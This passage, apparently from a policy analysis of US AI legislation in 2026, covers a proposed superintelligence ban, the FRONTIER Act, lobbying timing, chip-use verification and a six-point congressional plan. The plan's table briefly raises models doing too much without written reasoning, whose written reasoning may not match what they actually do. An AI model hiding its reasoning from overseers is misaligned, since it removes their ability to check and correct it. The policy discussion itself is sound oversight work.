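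There is no sign that the comparison changed a vote, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 the following month. Opponents also use the same language about much milder measures. In Townhall, the former congressman calls the three chip bills "sweeping", although the leaders of both parties in Congress now support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Moderates who kept quiet about a ban would probably still be called extremists.

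Sanders announced his plan on 3 September 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that within weeks ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up existing AI oversight bills. This may be a positive effect of the plan, but the members could also have been responding to a warning from Jacob Coxon, a resigning Anthropic researcher, that AI could kill everyone within a decade, or to calls from the heads of the main AI companies for a slower pace. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded more cautiously that Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy.

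The evidence is too weak to justify promoting a ban to help audits or suppressing one to protect them. People should support a ban if they think it is right. Anyone promoting a modest bill can reduce the risk of guilt by association if they keep its text separate from any ban and are ready to explain what the bill doesn't do.

A radical bill can also provide language for a more modest one. Casar stressed that the Ban Act targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI without human input, and in November he called a narrower ban on only that a priority for the next Congress. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act addresses the same subject through disclosure and audits. If negotiators want something between the two, they can draw on both texts.

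### Pressing now or preparing for the next crisis

Supporters of any measure also have to decide when to push. Dean Ball, who drafted most of the AI Action Plan, argued for waiting in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (Wiblin, 2025). He thinks government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", with officials responding to the public's impulse. Ball takes the risks seriously and expects some form of superintelligence within 20 years, but he argues that rules written before people have seen the problem may lack consent and address the wrong thing.

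Wiblin guesses that willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater than today, in which case a month of drafting now might achieve more than a month of lobbying. He also expects the politics to change. Current bills are designed to interfere with companies as little as possible, but after a bad enough event the public may want interference. Politicians will have to explain their remedy in a phrase, which he thinks will be "ban superintelligence". Specialists would then need text that sets out workable rules for doing so.

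Having a text ready saves time. Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to turn their discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act, and *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The history of drug regulation suggests the same, since officials had prepared for years before thalidomide. But in most of these cases something passed, and nobody has counted the drafts that were ready during a crisis and made no progress.

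The FRONTIER Act may be one of those. Members had already introduced it when Coxon's warning spread in September. Dozens of lawmakers from both parties then promoted proposals of their own, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, Ro Khanna called for a new agency, and Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session. The article reported little indication that any of this would produce a law, and three months later none of it had. Supporters had a bill ready when the crisis came, but they still lacked floor time and the backing of House leaders and the president.

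The best argument for pushing for AI safety bills now is that supporters can't assemble sponsors, committee allies and a record of answered objections in the week after a disaster. Bills that fail in 2027 could still produce those things. The risk is that legislators who vote against a weak bill in calm conditions may feel bound by that position later.

Some measures also need working technology as well as a written proposal. Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a British company that builds tools to verify how AI chips are being used. He told 80,000 Hours that if the United States and China agreed to pause frontier training next month, the only way to verify compliance would be to shut down data centres entirely. With better tools, the chips could keep serving existing models, so a pause would be much less disruptive. Amodo's pilot repeats a cluster's work on a separate server and checks that the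 agreed model accounts for all the network traffic. Milton estimates that only about 50 engineers in the world work on this problem, and custom hardware takes a long time to design, test and manufacture.

The choice should therefore depend on how long a measure takes to prepare. Trained evaluators, verification tools and a funded agency take a long time to build, so their supporters should push for them now, while they need little money. A licensing system or a pause has little chance of adoption before Trump leaves office or opinion shifts sharply. Its supporters should spend most of their time drafting the legislation, though introducing it would still reveal objections. Wiblin's figure of 10 or 100 times is a guess, and a plan that succeeds only if a catastrophe happens at the expected time could waste the time people spend on it.

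### The 80,000 Hours plan for the new Congress

80,000 Hours has published a plan by Wiblin that combines these approaches. He wants a slower AI race while models are around human level, but thinks a veto rules that out for now. Meanwhile, he wants Congress to work around the veto by passing measures that both parties already like, putting money for CAISI into must-pass bills, questioning nominees for senior posts, and holding hearings.

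The hearings are the most immediately practical part, since they need only a willing committee chair. Wiblin wants company staff to answer specific questions under oath, such as how much computing power their largest current models use and whether they withheld embarrassing safety results. Their answers could supply the evidence a later bill needs. He considers confirming nominees the least important route.

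For the period after another shock, he offers six ideas.

| Proposal | How it would work | An obvious difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of computing power for customers | Caps what a company can spend on building new models | Companies could relabel research as customer service |
| Six-month delay on internal use | Staff could use only models that finished training at least six months earlier | Inspectors would have to see inside the company |
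| Limits on hidden reasoning | Bans models that can do too much without writing out their reasoning | The written reasoning may not match what the model is doing |
| Government auditors inside companies | Officials could check claims directly | The government has few qualified people |
| Fast court review | Companies could quickly overturn plainly political decisions | Judges would have to decide technical questions at speed |
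| No preemption | State AI laws would stay in force | Companies want a single national standard |

The first idea is the most original. It would let a regulator adjust how much AI development to allow, instead of only allowing or forbidding it. If companies had to use at least 60 per cent of their computing power for customers, at most 40 per cent would be left for research and training. Raising the minimum to 80 per cent would halve that to 20 per cent. Customers would keep their products, which answers one of the main objections to a ban. But the rule limits only the share of computing power used for research and training, so a company that doubled its total could do twice as much research under the same percentage. The regulator would have to keep raising the minimum as companies added computing power.

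Including court review shows some political foresight. The administration's treatment of Fable 5 gave companies reason to fear arbitrary decisions, and even if one president uses the power for safety, another could use it to punish a critic.

Wiblin cites polls in which 67 per cent of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and four in five would keep safety rules even if they slowed development. The polls show that the public is receptive, but they don't measure support for any of the six ideas. Wiblin doesn't estimate how likely each idea is to pass, and he hasn't published statutory text for them, so by Green-Lowe's standard they still need to be drafted.

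The near-term half of this recommendation is well supported by how Congress works. The other half depends on another shock, whose timing no one can control. Readers who think such a shock is unlikely can still accept the case for hearings and CAISI funding.

### Signs that a proposal is getting serious consideration

Supporters who have chosen a measure need to know whether officials are considering it or only being polite. Outsiders can look for five signs, some of which are stronger evidence than others.

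| Sign | What to look for | How much it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Official drafting help | A draft from the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel | Little: the office drafts for any member |
| A hearing | Witnesses answering questions about particular clauses | A fair amount, but little if the session covers AI in general |
| Agency comments | Written views from the office that would carry out the measure | A good deal, even if they are hostile, because staff have studied the text |
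| A cost estimate | A figure from the Congressional Budget Office | A lot, though it usually comes only after a committee has approved the bill |
| Opponents' spending | Lobbying reports that name the bill | A fair amount: companies rarely pay to fight a bill they expect to die |

Drafting help is weak evidence that a bill could pass. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) carries the mark of the Senate's Legislative Counsel, although it would halt the construction of new data centres and had hardly any chance in a Republican Senate.

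Opponents' spending is also hard to interpret, because American lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on but give only one total for all its lobbying, so outsiders can't tell how much it spent on each bill. Senator Jim Banks's figure for Nvidia's lobbying against his 2025 chip bill may be too high, but the company evidently thought the bill might pass.

The signs also appear in a rough order, so a missing sign counts against a proposal only once it is due. Ten weeks after its introduction, the Ban Act had a full text and a referral to one committee in each chamber, which is as far as most bills get. With only a month left in that Congress, this is little evidence about the bill's prospects. If Sanders and Casar reintroduce it in January, the sign to look for by the summer of 2027 is a scheduled committee session on its text.
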